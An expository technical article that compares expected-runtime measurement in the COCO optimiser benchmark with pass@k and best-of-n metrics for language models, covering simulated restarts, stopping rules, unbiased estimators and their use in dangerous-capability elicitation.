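# Expected runtime, pass@k and best-of-n: can repeated language-model attempts be aggregated like optimiser restarts?

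## Two ways to measure a process that can be tried again

Expected runtime, pass@k and best-of-n all deal with random processes that can be restarted after a failure. Expected runtime comes from the benchmarking of optimisation algorithms and is the average amount of computation needed to reach a set goal when an algorithm is restarted until it succeeds. Pass@k and best-of-n come from work on language models. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Best-of-n is a procedure that draws n answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score.

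### Optimisers and language models

A randomised optimiser searches for the input that minimises a function, usually with no information about the function except the values it returns. An engineer might use one to look for the wing shape with the least drag, with a simulator computing the drag of each shape. The optimiser proposes a candidate, receives its value, uses that value to choose the next candidate, and keeps the best one found so far. The starting point is random, and often the proposals are too, so two runs on the same function can end in different places. One may get stuck in a mediocre region that the other never enters. The usual remedy is to restart from a new random point.

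*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform on which researchers have compared well over a hundred such algorithms. The platform measures runtime in function evaluations, the number of candidates tried, because this count does not depend on the computer or the programming language. The count can mislead when one algorithm does far more computation between evaluations than another, and *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) recommends reporting processor time as well.

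A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A different early draw can lead to a different solution, so the same model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. However, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's best-practice guide for outside evaluators, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

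An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on one task from a fresh start (for an optimiser, the word is "run"). It may be a single short answer to a quiz question, or it may take hundreds of steps and millions of tokens when the model is an agent, which works in a loop with tools such as a command line. The *solve rate* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds on a given task under a given protocol, which includes the prompt, the tools and the limits. The limits often include a *token cap*, which stops an attempt after a set number of tokens even if the model hasn't finished.

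An optimiser gets a value back for every candidate, while a language model's attempt is more often just marked pass or fail by a *checker*. The checker, whose quality matters a great deal, may be a suite of software tests, an answer key, or another model trained to score answers.

### A curve and two cuts

A graph of an optimiser's progress plots the quality of the best result so far against the computation used. The line rises in a step when a new candidate improves on the best, and otherwise stays flat.

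In a companion paper on performance assessment, Hansen and colleagues reduce the choice of measurement to two cuts through this picture. In *fixed-budget measurement*, the analyst draws a vertical line at a chosen budget and reads off the quality reached, while in *fixed-target measurement*, the analyst draws a horizontal line at a chosen quality and reads off the budget needed to reach it. They prefer fixed-target measurement because its results are easy to interpret. Anyone can understand "Algorithm A is ten times faster than algorithm B at solving this problem", but "A's error is half of B's" is hard to interpret because nobody can tell in advance how much harder it is to halve the error on that particular function.

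The vertical cut has the advantage of always giving a result. Every real computation has a limited budget, as *Benchmarking in Optimization* points out, whereas some runs never reach the target, and the analyst then needs a rule for handling them. With a large enough budget, however, every algorithm solves the problem, and the vertical cut can no longer distinguish between them.

Language-model attempts can be plotted on the same graph if the vertical axis shows success instead of quality. The line for one attempt stays at zero until the model produces a correct result, then jumps to one. The average over many attempts is a curve that rises as more of them succeed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) draw their curves this way in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with tokens on the horizontal axis. Hansen's objection to vertical cuts is somewhat weaker here, because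 a 60% chance of success can be interpreted on its own, unlike an error of 0.003.

To illustrate both measures, suppose two models try the same programming task. Model A solves it in 20% of attempts and uses 10,000 tokens per attempt, successful or not. Model B solves it in 50% of attempts and uses 40,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts are independent, and a test suite detects a success immediately.

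| Tokens spent | Attempts by A | Chance A has solved it | Attempts by B | Chance B has solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 59% | 1 | 50% |
| 80,000 | 8 | 83% | 2 | 75% |
| 160,000 | 16 | 97% | 4 | 94% |

A vertical cut at 40,000 tokens gives a 59% chance of success for A and 50% for B. For a horizontal cut with a working program as the target, A needs an average of five attempts, or 50,000 tokens, and B needs an average of two, or 80,000 tokens. B therefore uses 1.6 times as many tokens per success.

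The 50,000 tokens are an average over sequences of attempts that vary widely in length, and somebody who sets aside that much for model A still fails about one time in three. Which model does better also depends on whether they get equal numbers of attempts or equal numbers of tokens. With one attempt each, B succeeds 50% of the time and A 20%, but A does better with equal tokens.

Something similar happens with real models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares eighteen of them on 507 business tasks, with twenty attempts per task, and divides each model's total cost, including failures, by its number of successes. GPT-5.6-sol is cheapest, at $0.127 per success. Claude Opus 5 has the highest solve rate averaged over tasks but costs $0.475 per success, nearly four times as much. When only tasks solved in all twenty attempts count, GPT-5.6-sol drops from first to third on cost, and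 GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth to second.

### Any right answer, or the one returned

If the solve rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

That formula produced the percentages in the table. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out. Because solve rates differ between tasks, putting the average solve rate into the formula generally gives a higher number. A related term is *coverage*, the share of a benchmark's tasks solved by at least one of the attempts actually drawn.

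Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k responses is correct. Best-of-n returns a single response, which may be wrong even when another of the n is correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) formalises best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to predict how good a response is) that scores n independent responses. The procedure succeeds only if the highest-scoring response is correct.

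*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) relates the two measures. Pass@k does not depend on how an answer is selected. No method that picks one of the k answers can have a success rate above pass@k, and a method reaches pass@k only if it picks a right answer whenever there is one. The paper calls the shortfall the generation-verification gap. The gap can be zero for formal mathematics, because the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, but reward models and language models prompted to act as judges accept many wrong answers.

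The gap between best-of-n and pass@n can be large even when the checker is fairly good. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. With a perfect checker, best-of-32 returned a right answer for 77% of the questions, the same as pass@32. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, the figure fell to 53%. To see why, suppose only 2 of the 32 answers to a question are right. A checker that errs a tenth of the time will accept about 3 of the 30 wrong answers along with the right ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers will probably be wrong. Reading pass@32 as the accuracy a user would get therefore assumes a perfect checker.

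### Elicitation and the price of a success

Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping somebody build a biological weapon. An evaluator who underestimates the model may approve something harmful, so evaluators use *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word slightly more broadly, for bringing out ability at whatever level the purpose of the evaluation requires.) Repeated sampling is a standard elicitation technique. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists generating several responses and choosing the best alongside better prompts, access to tools and teams of models that criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance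 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Giving a single attempt a larger budget is also a form of elicitation. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. None completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have recorded a failure caused by the cap.

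Such an evaluator can use both cuts. The vertical cut shows what an attacker with a given budget could get out of the model. The horizontal cut shows what a working attack would cost, and therefore who could afford it. McFadyen and colleagues make the related point that the expensive end of their curves is informative about well-resourced actors, and the cheap end about how accessible misuse is to everyone else. If token prices fall, a success that still takes 50 million tokens will cost less, and a capability that only a state could pay for may come within reach of a criminal group.

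The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). One example the code gives is adjusting test-time compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task). The practices recorded in the paper include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

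The right statistic for a threat depends partly on whether the attacker can tell which attempts succeed. An attacker trying to break into a server can see when an exploit works, so one success in fifty may be enough, and pass@50 is a fair summary, though it doesn't account for the risk that the failures set off an alarm. A novice with fifty versions of a laboratory protocol has no comparable test, so best-of-n with a poor checker is probably a better description.

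### Five conditions for borrowing the optimiser's method

Researchers who benchmark optimisers take a few runs, use them to simulate restarting until one succeeds, and report the average runtime. An evaluator with a log of language-model attempts could calculate the same average, but whether it would mean the same thing depends on five conditions. Hansen and colleagues state or discuss most of these conditions for optimisers, and a good optimiser benchmark can be designed to meet them.

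- A checkable target. Restarting until success assumes that somebody can tell when to stop. In optimisation the function value settles this for free. For an essay or a research plan nothing does.
- Independent attempts. Each attempt must start afresh, with nothing carried over from earlier ones. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, and in one of their conditions told it whether each was correct. Those submissions build on one another, so they do not count as restarts.
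- Tasks of like difficulty. Hansen and colleagues pool about fifteen runs on shifted or rotated versions of one function, on the assumption that all versions have the same distribution of runtimes. Benchmark questions are rarely versions of one another. If one task has a solve rate of 1 in 2 and another of 1 in 1,000, pooling them suggests about four attempts per success, which is badly wrong for the second task.
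- Runs that end by themselves. The cost of failures goes into the expected runtime, so whoever decides when a failing run stops also influences the result. Model A in the invented example fails four times, on average, before it succeeds. If each failure dragged on to a cap of 40,000 tokens, the expected cost would rise from 50,000 tokens to 170,000 with no change in the solve rate.
- At least one success. Without one, the simulated restarts never stop and the expected runtime has no value. A hundred failed attempts put the first success somewhere past the hundredth, and give no estimate of how far past.

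## Simulated restarts in the COCO optimiser benchmark

Hansen and colleagues designed COCO so that an analyst can treat separate runs as restarts of one another. Its main suite, BBOB (black-box optimisation benchmarking), contains 24 mathematical functions. One is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, while others have many dips, and an optimiser can settle in the wrong one. The designers know the lowest value of every function, so they can define success exactly. An optimiser hits a target when it finds a point whose value is within a chosen margin of the minimum. An analysis may use dozens of margins, such as 51 from 100 down to 0.00000001, and a single run gives a runtime for every target it reaches.

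Instances are the shifted and rotated versions of a function. According to *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization* (2020), the 2009 protocol required three runs on each of five instances, and the 2010 protocol changed this to one run on each of fifteen.

Fifteen runs is a small sample, and several may fail on a hard target. A failed run shows only that reaching the target would have taken longer than the run lasted. COCO uses simulated restarts to fill in the missing runtimes.

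### Why COCO measures only runtime

Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because they allow comparisons such as "seven times faster", which rankings cannot provide. These comparisons require a ratio scale, meaning a measure with a true zero, so that division makes sense. A count of function evaluations meets this requirement because twice the count is twice the work. The journal version of their paper, *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking* (2022), still calls runtime "the only performance measure with a generic, meaningful, and quantitative interpretation".

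There is also a more technical argument for comparing runtimes rather than errors. Many optimisers use only the order of function values, not their size. If a function whose values are all positive is squared, such an optimiser makes the same moves and reaches the corresponding target in the same time. But an error that was half of a competitor's becomes a quarter of it, although neither algorithm has changed its behaviour.

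Supporters of fixed budgets have decent answers to this. Although the values of a BBOB function have no units, values in engineering often do. If the function is the fuel consumption of an aircraft, an airline knows what a 2% reduction is worth and has no reason to square the values. Targets can also be hard to set because, as Tanabe (2021) points out in *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization*, they may depend on the best possible value, which is unknown in most real problems.

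Sometimes the budget is fixed in advance. A car maker that can run only 1,000 crash simulations, for example, wants to know how good its design will be after the last one. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) summarises Jansen and Zarges's case for fixed budgets. When the budget is too small to expect the optimum, they measure the expected quality of the best solution found. When it is larger, they recommend using the probability of finding the optimum within the budget, which is what a language model's success curve shows.

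Some researchers combine the two approaches by letting a budget determine the target. In COCO's setting for expensive problems, the analyst picks several small budgets. For each one, the software finds the easiest target that a reference algorithm needs more than that budget to reach on average. *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) sets the target to the value that 1,000 random guesses would be expected to reach. Results are still measured in evaluations, so their ratios still make sense, but the results now depend on the choice of reference. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) avoids choosing targets by using the share of runs that have reached each quality by each point in time.

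Overall, the case for runtime is strong for abstract test functions, but "only" seems too strong for optimisation in general.

### Fifteen runs, a thousand simulated runtimes

The procedure is based on a hypothetical algorithm that restarts the optimiser from scratch whenever a run ends without reaching the target. If a single run has any chance of success, this algorithm eventually reaches the target, so its runtime is defined even when many single runs fail to reach it.

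COCO doesn't carry out these restarts. It simulates them from the runs on record, and Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017), in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, give the procedure as a short program. In words:

1. Set the runtime to zero.
2. Pick one of the recorded runs at random, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
3. If that run failed, add all the evaluations it used and go back to step 2.
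4. If it succeeded, add the evaluations it needed to reach the target, and stop.

The total is one simulated runtime. COCO repeats this between a hundred and a thousand times for each target.

In an invented example, three of five runs reach the target, after 200, 300 and 400 evaluations, and the other two stop unsuccessfully after 1,000. One simulation might draw two failures and then the run that took 300, for a total of 2,300 evaluations. Most simulated runtimes are much shorter, because the first draw has a three-in-five chance of success. The next table shows how the simulated runtimes accumulate, and what changes if the two failing runs stop after 500 evaluations instead.

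| Evaluations | Simulated runtimes within that number, failures end at 1,000 | The same, failures end at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 60% |
| 900 | 60% | 84% |
| 1,400 | 84% | 94% |
| 2,400 | 94% | 99% |

COCO's main display graphs these percentages as a cumulative distribution. The horizontal axis shows the number of evaluations, and the vertical axis shows the share of simulated runtimes no longer than that number. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, pure random search on the bowl-shaped function with five input variables reaches almost 20% of the targets within 5,000 evaluations. COCO usually draws the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, so the horizontal gap between two algorithms' curves shows how many times faster one is than the other.

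The analyst can pool all the targets for one function, or for all 24 functions, into a single curve. Hansen and colleagues never pool results for different numbers of input variables, because a user knows that number in advance and can choose an algorithm to suit it. They also keep unsolved targets in the denominator, so the curve levels off below 100% if the algorithm never reaches some of them.

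Part of the curve is an extrapolation. In an experiment by Tušar and colleagues, no run lasted longer than 1,000 evaluations per input variable, but the curves kept rising past that point because the simulation joins several runs together. COCO marks the typical length of the failed runs with a cross, and the curve is less reliable beyond it. Simulating a thousand runtimes makes the curve smooth but adds no information to the original fifteen runs.

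### The formula for expected runtime

Nobody needs a simulation to get the average. Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The number of runs up to and including the first success then follows a geometric distribution, with a mean of 1/p. One of those runs is the success, so the average number of failures before it is

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p.

Each failure has the same expected cost, however many there are. The expected runtime is therefore

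ERT = mean successful runtime + ((1 − p)/p) × mean failed runtime.

To estimate it from data with S successes and F failures, replace p with S/(S + F). The factor (1 − p)/p becomes F/S. Multiplying the mean cost of a failure by F gives the total cost of all failures, so the second term is that total divided by S. The first term is the total cost of the successes divided by S. Adding them gives

ERT = all evaluations spent / number of successes.

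In the example, p is 0.6, the mean successful runtime is 300 evaluations, and there is an average of two-thirds of a failure per success. Each failure takes 1,000 evaluations, so the expected runtime is 300 + 0.667 × 1,000, or about 967. The shortcut gives the same answer by dividing 2,900 total evaluations by three successes. If the failures ended at 500 evaluations instead, the expected runtime would be 1,900 / 3, or about 633, about a third less.

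Hansen and colleagues trace the measure to a 1997 paper by Kenneth Price, who called it ENES. Auger and Hansen (2005), in *Performance Evaluation of an Advanced Local Search Evolutionary Algorithm*, derived the general formula along the lines above and called the measure success performance. The 2009 instructions for COCO's benchmark call it ERT, and the 2016 paper calls the estimate average runtime, or aRT.

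The 2005 paper also has two special cases. SP1 assumes that failed runs last as long on average as successful ones, and divides the mean successful runtime by p. For the five invented runs, SP1 is 500 however long the failed runs last. SP2 is for an optimiser whose failed runs all use up the full budget. On one of the paper's test problems, a noisy function with ten input variables, 7 of 25 runs succeeded, after 53,900 evaluations on average, and the others ran to the limit of 100,000. SP1 is 193,000 for this problem and SP2 is 311,000.

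Auger and Hansen also derive the variance, which probably deserves more attention than it gets. On the noisy function, the standard deviation of SP2's runtime is 306,000, about as large as the mean. For the five invented runs, the simulated runtime also has a standard deviation close to its mean, about 1,060 against 967. Its median is only 400, because 60% of the simulated runtimes contain no failure.

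Leaving out failed runs is worse, because the mean then doesn't reflect how often the optimiser fails. For the five runs, the mean would be 300, the same as for an optimiser that succeeded only once in a hundred runs and took 300 evaluations in that run. A table in IOHanalyzer's *Iterative Optimization Heuristics Profiler* gives this mean over successful runs, next to the number of runs that succeeded. The benchmarking tool's developers say that a version with simulated restarts is in preparation.

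### Why a shifted function can count as a repetition

The derivation assumes repeated runs on one problem, but COCO runs the optimiser on fifteen different instances. These runs count as repetitions only if their runtimes follow the same distribution, which Hansen and colleagues assume.

For some optimisers, there is a good argument for treating runs on randomly shifted copies of a function as restarts. These optimisers are translation-invariant, meaning that their behaviour depends only on their position relative to the landscape. Suppose the landscape shifts ten units to the right and the optimiser starts where it did before. Relative to the landscape, it now starts ten units further to the left, so its run will look just like a run on the original function from that other starting point. Fifteen random shifts are therefore equivalent to fifteen restarts from random points.

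Shifting the function between runs has practical advantages over repeating runs on the same function. A deterministic optimiser would produce the same run fifteen times on one fixed function. *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites* (2016) points out that running it on different instances gives a spread of runtimes that can be compared with those of any other optimiser. Shifting also prevents an algorithm from doing well merely because it tends to search near zero and the function's minimum is there.

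The equivalence holds only if the search space is unbounded, as Hansen and colleagues say in a footnote. In practice, people often restrict every variable to between −5 and 5. Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *BBOB Instance Analysis*. They ran eight optimisers 50 times on each of 500 instances of every BBOB function with five input variables, a total of 4.8 million runs, and checked whether results differed between instances by more than chance would explain.

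Only random search came close to giving the same results on every instance. SPSA gave different results even on the bowl, where the instances differ only in the position of the lowest point. Differential evolution and a variant of CMA-ES should be unaffected by shifts and rotations, but their results also differed between instances of some other functions. Long and colleagues suspect that the box causes these differences, because moving the lowest point towards an edge changes which part of the landscape lies inside the box and how good a typical starting point is.

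It's hard to say how much this affects expected runtimes, because the experiment compared the values reached after 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations rather than the time taken to reach a target. With so many runs, a statistical test can also detect differences too small to matter. On five of the functions, seven of the eight optimisers gave stable results. Instances of one BBOB function also generally differ less in difficulty than different functions do. The assumption seems good enough for comparing optimisers on BBOB, where designers chose the shifts and rotations to preserve each function's character.

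### Who ends a failing run

The fall from 967 to 633 in the example came entirely from the rule for when to stop an unsuccessful run. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) shows this dependence in its formula, where ERT is the mean runtime of successful runs plus the run limit B times the number of failures per success.

Hansen and colleagues consider the stopping rule part of the algorithm, though they allow that its effect on the score may look like a defect if one thinks of stopping rules as a trivial detail of the software. An optimiser that stops when it is stuck saves its user evaluations and deserves a better score. Stopping too early makes the score worse. If the five runs had all stopped at 250 evaluations, only the fastest would have succeeded, and ERT would be 1,200. They advise checking stopping rules before benchmarking, and report that numerical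 optimisation software often stops too early by default, while evolutionary software often stops too late.

A cap that the experimenter imposes is different, because it doesn't depend on when the algorithm would have stopped by itself. Suppose an optimiser always succeeds after between 500 and 1,500 evaluations, with every runtime in that range equally likely, so its true mean runtime is 1,000. An experimenter who cuts every run off at 700 will see about one run in five succeed, after 600 evaluations on average. The formula adds four failed runs of 700 evaluations each to that 600, giving an ERT of 3,400. This is higher than the true mean because the simulation repeatedly discards runs that would have succeeded and counts the evaluations spent starting again.

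Hansen and colleagues warn about this case in particular. If every run succeeds, there are no restarts to simulate and all the runtimes are real. If the failing runs ended by the algorithm's own rules, the simulation reflects what restarting that algorithm would do. But if the benchmark imposed the cap and fewer than half the runs succeed, the result is likely to be too pessimistic at or beyond the cap. Half is a natural place for the warning to begin, because below it the typical simulated runtime includes at least one truncated run. (The bias needn't always run in that direction, since a run that is hopelessly stuck gains nothing from more time, and whether restarting beats continuing depends on how many runs are like that.)

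COCO sets no budget, so experimenters may run an algorithm for as long as they like. Hansen and colleagues encourage them to let it stop by its own rules and then perform actual restarts. Longer experiments produce more successes, but with correspondingly longer runtimes, so the assessment stays roughly the same and becomes more precise. This assumes that an algorithm behaves the same at its thousandth evaluation whether its total budget is a thousand evaluations or a hundred thousand, but Tušar and colleagues point out that this is untrue of some algorithms.

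Different stopping rules can also make a bad choice of algorithm look good. Tanabe studied systems that examine a problem and pick an optimiser for it, and found an example on a hard function with five instances. An optimiser called HCMA solved two instances and stopped on the other three only after about 5 million evaluations each, for an ERT of 10.2 million. Another, HMLSL, solved none but stopped after 100,000 evaluations on each. In one run, a selection system chose HCMA for one instance, which it solved, and HMLSL for the other four. The system solved half as many instances as HCMA alone, but its ERT was 3.5 million, so it looked nearly three times as fast.

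Tanabe attributes the problem to the difference in stopping rules and recommends comparing such systems by SP1, which does not depend on the length of failed runs. The system is 2.3 times as slow as HCMA by that measure. Tanabe adds that the problem does not arise for a single optimiser or for several with identical stopping rules.

The shared-distribution assumption seems to cause the problem here too. After a failure, the simulation draws a run from any of the five instances, so a short failed run by HMLSL on the fourth can be followed by HCMA's success on the first. A real restart on the fourth instance would probably run HMLSL again, which has no recorded successes, so the ERT is calculated as if the system could solve problems that it may never solve.

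### One hard instance, or no success at all

When instances differ in difficulty, Hansen and colleagues still consider the result of simulated restarts a reasonable performance measure, but one with a less meaningful interpretation. The average is affected most. If an optimiser solves fourteen instances in 1,000 evaluations each and the fifteenth in a million, its average runtime is 67,600, which is far from the runtime on any of the fifteen. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues don't average over different functions or different targets. They would accept an average of the logarithms (a geometric mean), which for these fifteen runtimes is about 1,600. That is closer to the typical runtime, but it isn't an expected runtime, so it can't be used to set an evaluation budget.

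COCO leaves the expected runtime undefined when no run succeeds. Tanabe needs a number for every algorithm to average over functions, and follows earlier studies in substituting a penalty. The penalty is ten times the worst relative score of any optimiser in the comparison. It allows the algorithms to be ranked, but the factor of ten is a convention and doesn't estimate how long a success would take.

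A single success can determine whether an ERT exists. Suppose fourteen of fifteen runs fail after 1,000 evaluations each and the last succeeds after 500. The ERT is 14,500. If that run had also failed, there would be no ERT, even though the two results are statistically indistinguishable. Hansen and colleagues note that even four successes in fifteen are not significantly different from none at the 5% level.

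## pass@k on programming tasks

Short programming tasks suit simulated restarts well because a test suite can check whether a program works, and a model can write each new program without seeing its earlier ones. Evaluators usually report pass@k for these tasks rather than expected runtime, but the two are closely related, and the same record of attempts is enough to estimate both.

### From search trials to independent samples

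The pass@k metric grew out of research on turning pseudocode into C++ programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) gave their system a line-by-line description of a program and some test cases. The system generated up to 100 translations of each line, combined them into whole programs and tried the most probable combinations first. Each trial allowed one compilation and one run on the test cases. The main measure, "success rate at B", was the share of programs the system got right within B trials. It was about 25% for the first combination and 44.7% within 100 trials with the best search method.

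That is a fixed-budget measurement. Kulal and colleagues also made a fixed-target one by counting how many fewer trials a better search needed. Adding a component that predicted which line had caused a compilation error reduced the number of trials on 15.5% of the programs, by a median of 26. Their trials were not independent, because the search skipped programs it had already tried and used compiler errors to choose the next one. A hundred trials were therefore more like one optimiser run of a hundred evaluations than like a hundred restarts.

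In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues but apply it to independent samples. Their paper introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex wrote every solution from scratch, and a solution counted only if it passed all the tests. The model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and produced at least one correct solution for 70.2% with 100 samples each.

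These samples are close to optimiser restarts. Generation stopped when the model finished the function and began something else, so most attempts presumably ended on their own. But the problems differed greatly in difficulty. Three examples in the paper have solve rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so solving them would take about 1.1, 6 and 200 attempts on average.

### The unbiased estimator

The simplest way to measure pass@5 on a task is to make five attempts and record whether any succeeded. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but it is very noisy because it is always either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, n, and counted the successes, c. They used n = 200 per problem for values of k up to 100.

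The next step is to consider every group of k attempts that could be picked from the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A group without a success must come entirely from the n − c failures, so there are C(n − c, k) of those. The share of groups with at least one success is

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

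The formula is unbiased because it averages over all the groups, and each group has the same chance of failing. A group consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the solve rate. The groups overlap, but that affects only the variance of the average.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task and 2 succeed. Of the 15,504 possible groups of five attempts, 8,568 (55.3%) contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.447.

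A more obvious method, the *plug-in estimate*, puts the observed solve rate into the formula for pass@k, which gives 1 − (1 − 2/20)^5, or 0.410. Chen and colleagues reject it because it is too low on average. The chance that all k attempts fail is a convex function of the solve rate, so underestimating the solve rate raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. If the true solve rate is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.410. The plug-in estimate is correct when 2 of the 20 attempts succeed, but its average over all possible outcomes is only 0.378. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. A model can therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator took more samples.

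### What simulated restarts do with the same attempts

COCO simulates restarts by drawing recorded runs with replacement, so each draw from these 20 attempts has a 10% chance of being a success. The chance of at least one success in k draws is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This is the plug-in estimate that Chen and colleagues rejected, and it is exactly the curve of simulated runtimes when runtime is counted in attempts.

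| k | Unbiased estimate of pass@k | Plug-in estimate, or share of simulated restarts finished within k attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.763 | 0.651 |
| 15 | 0.947 | 0.794 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.878 |

Pass@k also determines the expected number of attempts. Let T be the number of attempts up to and including the first success. T is greater than k exactly when the first k attempts all fail, which has probability 1 − pass@k. The mean of a whole-number count like T is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. Taking pass@0 as zero,

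expected attempts = Σ (1 − pass@k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

= 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

On a graph of pass@k against k, this sum is the area between the curve and the line at 100%. If every attempt takes the same time, the expected runtime is the sum multiplied by that time.

With the plug-in estimates, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. COCO's formula also gives 10, since it divides 20 attempts by 2 successes. With the unbiased estimates, the sum is only 7, because they reach 1 at k = 19 and the terms are zero from there on. In general, the unbiased estimates give a sum of (n + 1)/(c + 1).

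The 7 is an unbiased estimate of a slightly different quantity, the average number of attempts made by somebody who gives up after 21. Twenty recorded attempts are enough to estimate this, because somebody who reaches the 21st attempt has made 21 whether or not it succeeds. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) studies AUC@k, the average of pass@1 through pass@k. This metric contains the same information, since the expected number of attempts with a limit of k + 1 is 1 + k × (1 − AUC@k). In the example, AUC@20 is 0.70, which again gives 7.

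The identity holds for one task and one protocol at a time. The expected number of attempts, averaged over a benchmark, is infinite if even one task is impossible. The protocol matters because the best temperature depends on k, as Chen and colleagues found. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature gives more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one. A curve that uses the best temperature at each k combines several processes, so the area above it can be smaller than the expected number of attempts at any single temperature.

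### Why 1/p has no unbiased estimator

Pass@5 has an unbiased estimator, but the ratio n/c is not an unbiased estimator of the expected number of attempts. With a true solve rate of 0.1, about 12% of evaluations with 20 attempts contain no success, so the ratio is undefined. In the rest, it averages 11.5, while the true expected number of attempts is 10.

No other formula can do the job if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance. Let g(c) be the estimate that a formula gives after c successes. Its average value is

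Σ g(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c), summed over c = 0, 1, …, n.

The average of g is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whatever g is. Since (1 − p)^k has degree k, an unbiased estimator of pass@k can exist when k is no greater than n, but not for larger k. No unbiased estimator of 1/p exists for any n, because 1/p is not a polynomial. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, while the average of g approaches g(0), the finite value that the formula gives when every attempt fails.

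The same conclusion applies to the sum for expected attempts, because it needs pass@k for every k and 20 attempts provide unbiased estimates only up to k = 20. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that estimating pass@k for k larger than n, the number of attempts per task, requires a model of how solve rates vary between tasks. Tironi and colleagues similarly recommend the unbiased estimator when there are at least k attempts per task and a fitted distribution of solve rates otherwise. With 10 attempts per task, the average error in AUC@60 was 5.1 percentage points using plug-in estimates and 2.9 using their fitted distribution.

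The evaluator can get round the problem by changing when to stop. If attempts continue until the first success, their number has a mean of 1/p, so the count itself is an unbiased estimate. Continuing until s successes and dividing the total number of attempts by s is also unbiased, and less noisy. This is still n/c, but now c is fixed in advance and n is random. The standard error is √((1 − p)/s) of the true value, so ten successes always give an error below 32%, however hard the task. (An evaluator who samples this way and also wants pass@k should leave out the final attempt before applying the unbiased formula, because that attempt is always a success.)

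The drawback is that ten successes on a task with a solve rate of 1 in 1,000 take 10,000 attempts on average, and an impossible task never finishes. Limiting the number of attempts brings back the original problem. Pilditch points out in *Knowing When to Stop* that evaluations often use the same number of attempts for every item. The paper introduces optstop, a tool that stops sampling an item when its estimate is precise or stable enough. According to AISI, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of planned trials on public benchmarks. This is a good way to save money, but stopping at a given precision is different from waiting for a set number of successes, and it doesn't make n/c unbiased.

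### How precise the estimates are

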